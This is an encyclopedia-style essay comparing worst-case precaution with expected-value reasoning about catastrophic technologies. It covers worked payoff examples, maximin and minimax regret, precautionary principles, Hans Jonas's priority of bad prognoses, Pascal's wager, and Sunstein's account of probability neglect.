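# Worst-case precaution and expected-value reasoning about catastrophic technologies

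## Decision rules for choices about dangerous technologies

Worst-case precaution and expected-value reasoning are two ways of deciding what to do about a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Worst-case precaution means guarding against the worst outcome each option could bring, while expected-value reasoning means weighing all the outcomes, good and bad, by their probabilities. The two often lead to the same choice, but they lead to different ones when the possible catastrophe is very large and its probability is small or unknown. Many people have seen the risks of nuclear power, genetically modified crops, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence in this way.

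The German philosopher Hans Jonas, the best-known advocate of precaution in philosophy, held that predictions of disaster deserve more weight than predictions of benefit. In law and policy, a similar concern led to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. Regulators had often waited for such proof. Proof that asbestos causes lung disease came too late to prevent much of the damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* (2020). West Germany based its environmental policy of the mid-1970s on a forerunner of the principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and the United Nations adopted the idea in its World Charter for Nature in 1982. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that at least fourteen international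 documents contained some version of it. Sunstein is also one of the principle's leading critics. He and other critics draw on decision theory, the study of rational choice, where the standard advice is to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

### Three options and one unknown

Suppose a society must decide about a new technology that is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can tell in advance which. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. The society can deploy the technology as it is, deploy it with safeguards that reduce the benefit but limit the damage, or forgo it. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units of benefit to the whole society.

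| Option | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −10,000 |
| Deploy with safeguards | +80 | −1,000 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are made up. The example assumes that p depends on the technology and not on the society's choice, so the safeguards reduce the harm but not its probability.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the three options that gives:

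- Deploy: 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 100 − 10,100p
- Deploy with safeguards: 80 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 80 − 1,080p
- Forgo: 0

A break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe, p, at which two options have the same expected value. Deploying without safeguards and deploying with them break even when 100 − 10,100p = 80 − 1,080p, which gives p = 20/9,020, or about 0.22%. Deploying with safeguards and forgoing the technology break even at p = 80/1,080, or about 7.4%. A society that maximizes expected value therefore deploys without safeguards when p is below 0.22%, with safeguards when p is between 0.22% and 7.4%, and not at all when p is higher.

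| p | Deploy | Deploy with safeguards | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **89.9** | 78.9 | 0 |
| 1% | −1 | **69.2** | 0 |
| 5% | −405 | **26** | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −28 | **0** |

The first threshold is low because safeguards lower the payoff by only 20 units if the technology turns out safe but raise it by 9,000 if it turns out dangerous. They therefore improve the expected payoff once the probability of danger exceeds about one in 450. Without safeguards as an option, the society would deploy the technology if that probability were below roughly 1% and forgo it if it were higher. So in most of the range where safeguards are the best choice, a society that could only deploy or forgo the technology would forgo it.

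Expected value treats a loss of 10,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 1,000, and a chooser may reasonably disagree. Expected utility allows for risk aversion by replacing these amounts with how much each outcome matters to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Bernoulli, writing in 1738. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats is worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but not to a pauper, because money matters more to people who have little of it. A risk-averse society might likewise count the loss of 10,000 as though it were 50,000 and the loss of 1,000 as though it were 2,000. The break-even points then drop to about 0.04% and 3.8%. This risk aversion makes the society more cautious at any given p, but as long as the weights are finite, deployment still comes out best if the probability is low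 enough.

The calculation needs more than a ranking of outcomes, as the same encyclopedia entry shows with an umbrella example. The chance of rain is 60%. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving it now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Anyone who applies expected utility to a catastrophe must therefore judge, at least roughly, how much worse it is than ordinary outcomes.

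### When nobody can supply p

The argument so far has depended on p. Even when p is known, the two camps can disagree about how much weight to give the worst outcome, but the harder dispute is over what to do when p is unknown. Writers on the subject distinguish several ways in which p can be unknown.

Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. In the example, the chooser would have the payoff table but no value for p. Under *bounded uncertainty*, which lies between the two, the chooser knows only that the probability falls within some range. Under *ignorance*, the chooser doesn't know all the possible outcomes, so the table may lack a column. The Internet Encyclopedia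 of Philosophy and much of the literature use "uncertainty" for both the Knightian and the bounded case, so two authors can seem to disagree when they are describing different situations.

Expected value can sometimes settle a choice even when p is known only within a range. If every expert puts p between 1% and 5%, safeguards have the highest expected value throughout that range, so the society doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range is 1% to 20%, it includes a break-even point, and expected value alone doesn't identify the best option. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that work with a whole range of probabilities.

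The existence of Knightian uncertainty is disputed. Expected utility theorists often take probabilities to be degrees of belief. On that view, a regulator who has thought about the technology always has some value for p, because they will be more or less confident that it is dangerous. These theorists can also appeal to representation theorems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains, these show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with one definite set of probabilities. A regulator who meets those conditions and insists on safeguards in the example is acting as if p lay between 0.22% and 7.4%.

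This seems right as a description of the regulator but not much use as advice. A regulator who has no evidence about p and has not yet decided learns nothing from being told that the decision will imply some p. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) calls Knightian uncertainty real, against what he describes as a standard view in economics. That is a notable position for a critic of precaution, since it concedes that regulators may sometimes lack the probabilities needed to calculate expected value.

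An old way to assign p is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. With two possibilities, safe and dangerous, p is 50% and the society should forgo the technology. But the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If someone distinguishes nineteen ways for the technology to be safe and one for it to be dangerous, p falls to 5% and safeguards become the better choice, even though the technology is the same.

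### Rules that do without probabilities

*Maximin* is the rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the example are −10,000 for deployment, −1,000 for deployment with safeguards and 0 for forgoing, so a society that follows maximin forgoes the technology. It makes the same choice whether p is 50% or one in a billion, because the rule does not use p. The choice changes only if p = 0, because the dangerous column then drops out and the society deploys.

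Because maximin compares only worst cases, it can require a large sacrifice for a trivial gain in safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how the world turns out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst case is better by one unit, even if the chooser knows that the favourable state has a probability of 99%. Few defenders of maximin want it applied in such a case. John Rawls, whose theory of justice made the rule famous, confined it to special conditions, and most later defenders have followed him.

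*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in a given state of the world. If the technology is safe, deploying it is best, and the regret is 20 for using safeguards and 100 for forgoing the technology. If it is dangerous, forgoing it is best, and the regret is 10,000 for deploying and 1,000 for using safeguards. The largest regrets are therefore 10,000 for deploying, 1,000 for using safeguards and 100 for forgoing, so forgoing is also the choice under minimax regret, again at every p above zero.

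The agreement depends partly on the numbers chosen. Suppose the technology is worth 2,000 if safe, or 1,980 with safeguards, and the rest of the table is unchanged. The largest regret is now 2,000 for forgoing the technology and 1,000 for using safeguards, so minimax regret switches to safeguards. Maximin still favors forgoing the technology, however large the benefit. Using safeguards has a higher expected value than forgoing the technology as long as p is below about 66%.

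Maximin and minimax regret lead to opposite choices in a case closer to real policy, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and is worked through in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake seems to be dying, and someone proposes adding iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die regardless. The treatment harms animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, and the death of the lake is a loss of 12. In the three scenarios, treating the lake therefore yields −5, −5 or −17, and leaving it alone yields −12, 0 or −12. Under maximin, leaving the lake alone is better because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treatment. Under minimax regret, treatment is better because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

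Hansson argues that maximin is the properly precautionary rule because precaution means avoiding worst cases. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel concludes that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, since they contradict each other. Minimax regret also requires more information. Maximin only requires ranking the outcomes, but regrets are differences between the values of outcomes, so calculating them requires the same kind of numerical values as expected utility.

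An article on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, recommends that AI regulators use maximin when a technology has uncertain costs and benefits and a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that maximin is tempting under Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, but warns that it has serious problems when removing the worst case is itself costly or risky, or means giving up very large benefits.

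### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Governments have mostly written precaution into law without naming a decision rule. The usual example of a weak precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The usual example of a strong one comes from a meeting in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should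 take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

Steel divides any precautionary principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement have similar knowledge conditions, since both permit action before the science is settled. Principle 15 has a stricter harm condition because it requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread Statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. The recommended precautions also differ, as Principle 15 only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures, while the Wingspread Statement calls for action and has no test of cost. Principle 15 does not address the burden of proof.

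In the three-option example, Principle 15 only prevents officials from refusing safeguards merely because p is unproven. They may still ask whether the safeguards are worth 20 units. Sunstein regards weak versions of the precautionary principle as truisms that no reasonable person would reject, though he thinks they are worth stating. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

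Precautionary principles at the strong end of the spectrum differ in what they require. Sunstein borrows a classification from the law professor Richard Stewart, who separates the regulatory tool from the uncertainty that prompts its use. One of Stewart's versions requires the best available technology for any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless its backers can show that the risk is not appreciable. Another prohibits the activity unless they can show the same. In the example, the first version means choosing safeguards and the second means forgoing the technology, and the outcomes differ by 80 units if the technology proves safe. Of the texts Sunstein collects, a declaration from a European conference on the seas comes closest to maximin. It treats a small doubt about safety as sufficient reason to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

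Reversing the burden of proof means that developers must show their products are safe up to some threshold, where previously opponents had to show danger up to some threshold. Some critics have read this as a demand for proof of harmlessness beyond any doubt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misconception. Much depends on where the law sets the threshold. Suppose officials set it at 0.22%, the first break-even point in the example. If the evidence establishes p precisely, it hardly matters who had to produce it. If nobody can estimate p, whoever carries the burden loses, so the technology goes ahead without safeguards if the public must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety. The burden also affects how long p stays unknown, because a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise has a reason not to investigate the risk.

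## Jonas's argument that bad prognoses should take priority

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) that bad prognoses should take priority in decisions that could end human life or permanently ruin it. His rule is much narrower than maximin and minimax regret, which apply to any choice. Dinneen writes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014) that it is generally accepted that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never mentions the principle by name.

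Jonas makes two claims that are easy to confuse, though a person can accept either and reject the other. The first, the heuristics of fear, is that we can find out what we value by imagining that we have lost it. The second, the priority of the bad prognosis, is that when we make decisions, well-grounded predictions of disaster should outweigh equally well-grounded predictions of benefit.

### Power without foresight

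*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), a lecture that anticipates the book's first chapter, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at human cleverness in making ships, nets and ploughs, but assumes that the earth will outlast the plough. Jonas thinks all earlier ethics shared this assumption. In his account, earlier thinkers assumed that nature needed no human care, that the consequences that mattered came soon, that people could wrong only their contemporaries, and that they could know how to behave well without science.

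Jonas argues that modern technology has changed this. Its effects are global, cumulative and often irreversible, so each generation faces a situation for which past experience is a poor guide. People's power to act now far exceeds their ability to predict the consequences. Ignorance of those consequences used to excuse an agent, but Jonas treats it as a reason for restraint.

He also thinks that Kant's ethics cannot supply the missing duty. Kant asks whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. But there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of people today choosing their own happiness even if it means later generations never exist. Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative: people must do nothing that would prevent genuinely human life from continuing indefinitely. He means it for public policy, since private conduct rarely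 has effects on that scale.

It is hard to dispute that our technological power exceeds our ability to foresee its effects, but this alone does not favour caution. If nobody can foresee a technology's distant effects, nobody can foresee its disasters, and a society that rejects it may lose equally unforeseeable benefits. Jonas recognises that anyone who dislikes a gloomy forecast can reply that the opposite is equally possible and go on as before. He therefore needs a further reason to treat the two forecasts differently, and he looks for it in what people stand to lose.

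### Fear as a way of finding out what we value

Jonas thinks that people often discover what they value only when they might lose it. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes him as writing, "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." A heuristic is an aid to discovery. In Jonas's, scientists describe a possible future, and readers imagine it in detail and learn what they want to protect by noticing what they recoil from. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a government breeds and conditions its citizens to be content. Everyone in the novel is safe and most are happy, so a reader who is still appalled has learned that they care about something besides safety and happiness.

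For this purpose, the imagined future only has to be possible. Dinneen explains that Jonas holds that a principle found this way can be certain even if the forecast that prompted it is doubtful, because the forecast is used to illustrate the principle, not to prove it.

The fear Jonas has in mind differs from the fear of violent death on which Thomas Hobbes built his political theory. People feel Hobbes's fear without trying, and Jonas expects it to do much to prevent nuclear war. He worries more about slow catastrophes, caused by growing production, consumption and population, whose victims will live long after the people who caused them. In his 1972 lecture he had said that fear fails with such distant prospects and had wondered whether ethics could manage without a sense of the sacred. His answer by 1979 was that people have a duty to cultivate the fear, first by picturing what might happen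 to later generations and then by letting the picture move them.

This seems sound as a method of discovery, within limits. Recoil is an unreliable guide because people also recoil from what is merely unfamiliar. Many people were appalled by in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, but their grandchildren regard it as ordinary medicine. A strong reaction is a reason to look for a threatened value, but someone still has to argue that the value is real. Even a strong reaction is no evidence of how likely the imagined future is. A person could learn from *Brave New World* to prize freedom and still decide about each new drug by calculating expected value.

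### Why disaster should weigh more than benefit

The priority rule therefore needs an argument of its own. In the German text, excerpted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, Jonas admits that he is putting the rule crudely: the prophecy of doom deserves more of a hearing than the prophecy of salvation. He limits it to decisions with what he calls apocalyptic potential, and he requires that the prediction of disaster have good grounds, as distinct from mere fearful fantasy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

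1. A great experiment with unknown results has more ways to go wrong than to go right, and where the foundations of human existence are at stake, humanity can afford almost no failures.
2. Technical change is fast and cumulative, which leaves little time to correct mistakes and less and less freedom to do so.
3. The existence of human beings is a precondition of every other good, so no gain could make up for losing it.
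4. In decisions of this size, then, well-grounded predictions of disaster should outweigh predictions of benefit that are just as well grounded.

Jonas supports the first premise by comparing the problem to a marksman's, who can hit the target in only one way but miss it in countless ways. Frequent misses are acceptable in small matters. Evolution has worked this way, through small steps that never put the whole of life at risk. Technology compresses many such steps into one enormous step and so loses the safety of slow trial and error.

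The marksman analogy is the weakest part of the argument. The number of ways to miss doesn't determine the probability of missing, just as listing nineteen ways for a technology to be safe and one way for it to fail doesn't make it 95% safe. Engineers aim for a particular result, and they usually test models and prototypes first. Most of their misses are also just disappointments, such as a drug that has no effect. But the contrast with evolution holds whether mistakes are common or rare, because a mistake large enough to affect everyone leaves nobody outside it to try again.

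On the second premise, Jonas observes that people take the first step freely but the second and all later steps depend on it. A city that builds its suburbs around the car can't easily go back to trams. He concludes that people should be most careful at the beginning, when they are still free to choose. But early choices are harder to reverse for some technologies than for others. Governments did withdraw leaded petrol and the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after both had come into common use. So the premise supports special caution about technologies that would be hard to withdraw much more than it supports caution about technology as a whole.

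Jonas's argument depends mostly on the third premise. Human beings are the only creatures who can take responsibility for anything, so Jonas makes their existence the first thing for which anyone is responsible. In a passage Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he says this holds whether or not humanity's past record shows that it deserves to continue. Jonas adds that the human capacities for truth, moral judgment and freedom are an inheritance from evolution, and that people who call this inheritance worthless rely on it to make that judgment. Because humanity has a great deal to lose, it cannot reasonably gamble as those with nothing to lose can. When critics call this pessimism, he replies that the greater pessimists are those who think so little of what exists that they would risk it for a possible improvement.

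Jonas does not claim to have proved that the existence of humanity is good. In 1972 he called the idea that a world is better than no world persuasive but impossible to prove. Dinneen points to an endnote in the book where Jonas concedes that a related axiom, that having purposes is better than having none, exploits a spontaneous preference. Most people share that preference, though perhaps less strongly than he does. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas argues that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness permanently outweighs happiness, and a reader who cares about how well people's lives go may well disagree.

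A reader can accept Jonas's premise and still reject his conclusion. A woman's life is a precondition of everything she enjoys, but she can still sensibly drive across town to see a friend. If something is a precondition of all other goods, losing it would be very bad, but it doesn't follow that every chance of losing it, however small, outweighs every benefit. Jonas has to answer that she may take risks with her own life but that nobody may take such risks with everyone's.

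### What one person may stake for others

Jonas writes that every action contains an element of gambling, because its effects are uncertain. Human lives are so entangled that almost everything a person does puts other people's interests at some risk, so nobody can entirely avoid betting with what belongs to others. Jonas accepts this as a kind of guilt that comes with acting at all. At this stage he rules out only recklessness, such as staking something important to others for a trivial purpose. People may be reckless with their own goods, though even there they may have duties that count against it.

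Jonas is stricter about risking everything another person has, above all their life. He thinks nobody may do that for private advantage, or even to save their own life. A statesman may do it in an extreme emergency, by leading a country into a war it might not survive, but only to prevent the worst, never to achieve a great good. His reason is that people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil.

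In Jonas's view, people undertake the great technological ventures to improve on what they already have, so these ventures do not qualify for the statesman's exception, and those who pursue them may not stake everything that future people have. Technology may also endanger humanity as a whole, which even a statesman may not do. A leader who risks the nation knows that humanity will survive its defeat, and may hope that the citizens would approve, but nobody could expect future humanity to approve of its own non-existence. Jonas thinks one can argue about an individual's right to suicide, but that humanity has no such right. He arrives at the axiom behind the priority rule, that no one may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

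Jonas's ban and maximin give different results in the three-option example. Suppose that −10,000 stands for human extinction and −1,000 for a disaster that humanity would survive in recognisable form. If the danger is well grounded, Jonas's ban excludes deployment without safeguards whatever the value of p. It allows the society either to deploy with safeguards or to forgo the technology, because neither option puts humanity as a whole at stake. Maximin requires the society to forgo the technology.

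The example assumes that safeguards make the disaster smaller, but many real safeguards only make it less likely. If they cut the probability of extinction from one in a hundred to one in a million, extinction is still possible, so the ban excludes this option too as long as the remaining danger is well grounded. Jonas gives no figure below which a risk to humanity becomes acceptable.

Jonas's appeal to the consent of future people doesn't justify ruling out very small risks to their existence. They would certainly reject a policy that was sure to prevent their existence, but they might well accept a one-in-a-billion risk of it in return for medicines that saved half their children. People alive today are mostly glad that their ancestors took some risks.

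The claim that technology serves only improvement is also too broad. A vaccine against a lethal epidemic is a means of rescue, and people who fear climate change could say the same of a new source of clean energy. Jonas's own exception would allow a society to take grave risks for such technologies, as long as humanity itself was not at stake. If using a technology and refusing it could each destroy humanity, the ban forbids both. The philosopher Neil Manson has raised this problem for precaution in general.

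### How much "essence" covers

Jonas's ban on risking humanity's "essence" is much vaguer than his ban on risking its existence. The technologies that worried him in his 1972 lecture included drugs or electrodes that control behaviour, genetic alteration of future people, and treatments that greatly extend the human lifespan. He suspected that a society that had conquered ageing would have few children and would lose the freshness with which the young see the world. He may be right, but if that counts as a threat to the essence of man, the ban covers research on ageing.

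Jonas meant the heuristics of fear to reveal the human essence by showing people what they recoil from. But people recoil from different things. Someone horrified by any alteration of human genes would draw the boundary of that essence differently from someone horrified by inherited disease.

Jonas's own terms allow a narrower reading. He says that evolution has entrusted human beings with the capacity for truth, moral judgment and freedom, and he bases the duty to preserve humanity on its capacity for responsibility. If the essence consists of these capacities, the ban covers technologies that could leave people unable to judge and choose for themselves. That would include mass behaviour control but probably not life extension. Jonas does not restrict himself to this reading, but without some such restriction officials could use the ban against almost any technology they found repugnant.

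### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Jonas compares his rule to the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, they gain eternal happiness, which has infinite value, and if God doesn't exist, they have given up only some passing pleasures. Infinite value multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists.

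Jonas describes his rule as a kind of Pascalian wager based on a duty towards humanity instead of a hope of reward. He thinks Pascal overlooked that any existence is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, so a person who gives up this life for an eternity that may not exist could also suffer an infinite loss. Jonas believes his own rule avoids this mistake because it protects something that already exists. He also says that the rule reverses Descartes's method. Descartes treated everything doubtful as false to find certain truth, while Jonas would treat a doubtful disaster as certain to decide well, if the disaster is possible and of the right kind.

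The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early draft written for a Cambridge workshop, gives the example of Odin, who might be the true god and might reserve a special hell for Christians. This is improbable, but if hell is infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives Christian belief an infinitely negative expected value alongside its infinitely positive one, so the calculation favours no option. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, because there is some chance that a man who ignores Pascal and does this will end up a believer.

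Jonas is open to a version of this, since he writes of risking an infinite loss for a finite gain. If extinction is infinitely bad, any act that could conceivably lead to it has an infinitely bad expected value, and an imaginative person can connect almost any act to extinction. Jonas would reply that his priority rule applies only to well-grounded predictions, which excludes Odin. This defence works, but it requires people to judge, at least roughly, how likely the predicted events are, so that they can separate well-grounded predictions from fantasies. Under Jonas's rule, then, probability determines which disasters count but not how much they count. It is not obvious why a disaster just above the threshold should override everything when one just below it has no weight at all.

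### A rule of thumb for consequentialists

Rendall treats the loss of humanity as finite rather than infinite, though far greater than any disaster in history, so probabilities still matter. He then argues that a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, has good reason to adopt Jonas's rule.

The argument begins with the difference between what to believe and what to do. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient's acne with either a drug that will relieve it or one that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably give the best result, but the doctor should prescribe the first. The same reasoning applies to choosing between theories. People often follow the expert they think is most likely to be right, which can be a serious mistake if an expert who is less likely to be right predicts a calamity.

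Rendall illustrates the point with a fire insurance example from the economist Martin Weitzman, who used it to defend his "dismal theorem" about climate catastrophe. A homeowner can buy $500,000 of cover for $200 a year. Two advisers disagree about the chance of a fire, and she finds the optimist somewhat more credible.

| Adviser | Chance of fire in a year | Her credence in the adviser | Value of the cover if the adviser is right | Value weighted by credence |
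|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | $50 | $30 |
| Pessimist | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | $500 | $200 |

If she followed only the more credible adviser, she would think the cover worth $50 and decline it. If she weights both advisers' estimates by her credence in each, the cover is worth $230, $30 more than the premium, so she should buy it. Most of that $230 comes from the adviser she thinks is probably wrong.

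This gives the pessimist a lot of influence but not automatic priority. The cover is worth its price as long as her credence in the pessimist is above one third. At 25% it would be worth only about $163, so she should not buy it. Jonas's rule applies when the two predictions are equally well grounded. If she therefore gives each a credence of 50%, the cover is worth $275, and his rule and expected value agree.

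The larger the possible loss, the less credence a pessimistic forecast needs to change the decision. In the three-option example, suppose that one expert puts p at 0.1% and another at 5%. Safeguards have a higher expected value than unprotected deployment if the society gives the second expert at least a 2.5% chance of being right. In that choice, the bad prognosis has nearly the priority Jonas wanted. But it does not support forgoing the technology, because even the second expert's 5% is below the 7.4% at which forgoing it becomes the best option.

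Rendall favours a rule over a fresh calculation for each decision because repeating the calculation would be impractical, and because people who treat each apocalyptic gamble as open to calculation may come to take such gambles lightly. Consequentialists often hold that people get better results by following good rules than by trying to work out the best action each time. Jonas himself calls the priority of the bad prognosis a pragmatic rule in the preface to the English edition. In an earlier article, *Climate change and the threat of disaster*, Rendall (2011) argued similarly that people who disagree about what justice between generations requires can still agree on keeping expected deprivation as low as possible.

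Rendall thinks the rule is workable only if it covers just a few dangers. He would include climate change and thermonuclear war, where scientists understand how the harm would occur and have good reason to think one course more dangerous than another. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. The most speculative case, adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, is that television signals attract hostile visitors from space. Rendall does not dismiss even this out of hand. He accepts that the rule will become much more restrictive if apocalyptic technologies multiply, but suggests that the fault might then lie with the technologies.

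The priority rule is probably most defensible as a rule of thumb, but in that form it is no longer quite Jonas's. He held that the duty is unconditional and does not depend on any calculation. A rule of thumb holds only as long as following it gives better results than the alternatives, so a consequentialist who was confident of having found an exception would have a reason to break it. The case for the rule is also weaker for someone who gives little weight to lives in the distant future, because the expected loss is then smaller.

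### Warnings that people heed and warnings they ignore

A successful warning can look like a mistake, because if people act on a prediction of disaster and the disaster doesn't happen, others will say that the danger was never serious. Jonas thought it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He writes that "to have been wrong may be their merit," since they make their predictions in order to prevent them from coming true.

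Jonas is right about the injustice, but people whose alarms were baseless can give the same reply. The absence of a disaster is equally consistent with a warning that worked and one that was unnecessary. To tell them apart, critics have to look at the evidence the alarmists had at the time and at how people responded. A society that follows the priority rule will learn slowly whether it has been too cautious, because it seldom finds out what would have happened if it had ignored a warning.

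The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who built on Jonas's work, worried more about warnings that people ignore. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls how Primo Levi tried to explain why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination. Levi quoted an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist. Dupuy concludes that a prophet of doom's main obstacle is people's ability not to see what is in front of them. He complains that officials invoke the precautionary principle to call for more research before anyone acts, as though the trouble were a lack of knowledge. In *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy (2013) finds the principle too weak for threats to humanity's survival.

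Dupuy's remedy is to change how people think about time. They usually picture the future as a set of branches, some of which avoid the catastrophe, and this makes it easy to put off acting. Dupuy asks them to regard the catastrophe as a real future event, imagine looking back on it, and ask what they could have done. He calls this attitude enlightened doomsaying. The difficulty is that nobody can avert a catastrophe that is truly fixed. Dupuy illustrates this with the biblical prophet Jonah, who fled because he foresaw that the people of Nineveh would repent and make his prophecy false. He developed his account of time partly to solve this problem. Even people who think he failed may find it useful to imagine looking back, since they can imagine a disaster as real without believing that it must happen.

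### Tyranny and the noble lie

Jonas doubted that prosperous people would give up their comforts voluntarily. In 1972 he pointed out that representative governments answer to present interests, while people not yet born have no lobby. In the later chapters of the 1979 book, he asked whether a communist state might be better than a liberal one at imposing austerity, and considered the merits of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". He also raised the possibility that leaders would have to deceive the public for its own good, as Plato's rulers do with the "noble lie".

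Dinneen reports severe criticism of these passages. Richard Wolin drew attention to Jonas's talk of tyranny and deception. Kerry Whiteside argued that authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's reasoning, because most people find the science hard to understand and will not limit themselves. Whiteside also complained that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealised communism. Marianna Gensabella Furnari called the appeal to the noble lie self-contradictory, since it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that ought to come from freedom.

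Dinneen replies that the passages themselves use the heuristics of fear. Jonas describes an ecological tyranny so that readers will recoil from it and accept moderate restraint while they still have a choice. He does discuss the failings of actual communist states, and he hopes at one point that "the grim truth can also inspire", which would make the lie unnecessary.

This reading fits Jonas's method, but it doesn't clear him. He also wrote that the change must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and Dinneen accepts that Jonas kept the noble lie as a last resort. If Jonas described a tyranny he didn't want in order to frighten his readers into moderation, they may also wonder which of his other predictions he made for effect.

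The priority rule does not depend on Jonas's politics, however. It leads to tyranny only if one also assumes that democracies cannot restrain themselves, and a reader can accept the rule and reject that assumption. The rule also provides a reason to reject the noble lie. It gives priority only to well-grounded predictions of disaster, and people find out whether a prediction is well grounded by examining the evidence openly. A government that deceived the public about the danger would make that examination impossible, and might eventually lose track of which dangers were real.

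## Sunstein's charge of probability neglect

Jonas wanted people to cultivate a fear of distant disasters, but Cass Sunstein worries that frightened people stop asking how likely a disaster is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) supported this claim with experiments and argued that government institutions should guard against the habit. If he is right, some public demand for precaution comes from a mistake rather than from a considered view, like Jonas's, about what people are entitled to risk.

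### What counts as neglect

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein claims that when a danger arouses strong emotion, even large differences in probability change people's behaviour much less than they should under expected utility theory. He doesn't claim that people ignore probability altogether. A person who would pay almost as much to escape a 1% chance of a disaster as to escape a 99% chance is neglecting probability. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest more cautiously that a dreaded scenario could "swamp or at least temper" the importance people give to differences in probability.

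The sign of neglect is therefore a reaction that stays nearly the same when the probability changes. Overestimating a probability is a different mistake. A traveller who wrongly believes that one flight in a thousand crashes may refuse to fly, but she will probably change her mind when she learns the true figure. A traveller who neglects probability may refuse even if she knows the true figure.

Many overestimates of probability come from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a summer of news about shark attacks, a swimmer may think an attack likely because she can easily picture one. This differs from probability neglect, in which she would give little thought to how likely an attack is. Sunstein admits that the two errors are hard to tell apart in practice, since a vivid image can cause both. He thinks neglect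 is the likelier explanation when people react as before even after officials have published the probability.

Reasoned risk aversion also differs from probability neglect. Sunstein gives the example of someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. Her expected loss was only 90 cents, but she may just dislike risk. If she would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, she is wrongly ignoring the difference in probability. The risk-averse society in the three-option example did take probability into account, since it still deployed the technology when p was low enough. A society that had a good estimate of p and followed maximin anyway would be deliberately neglecting probability.

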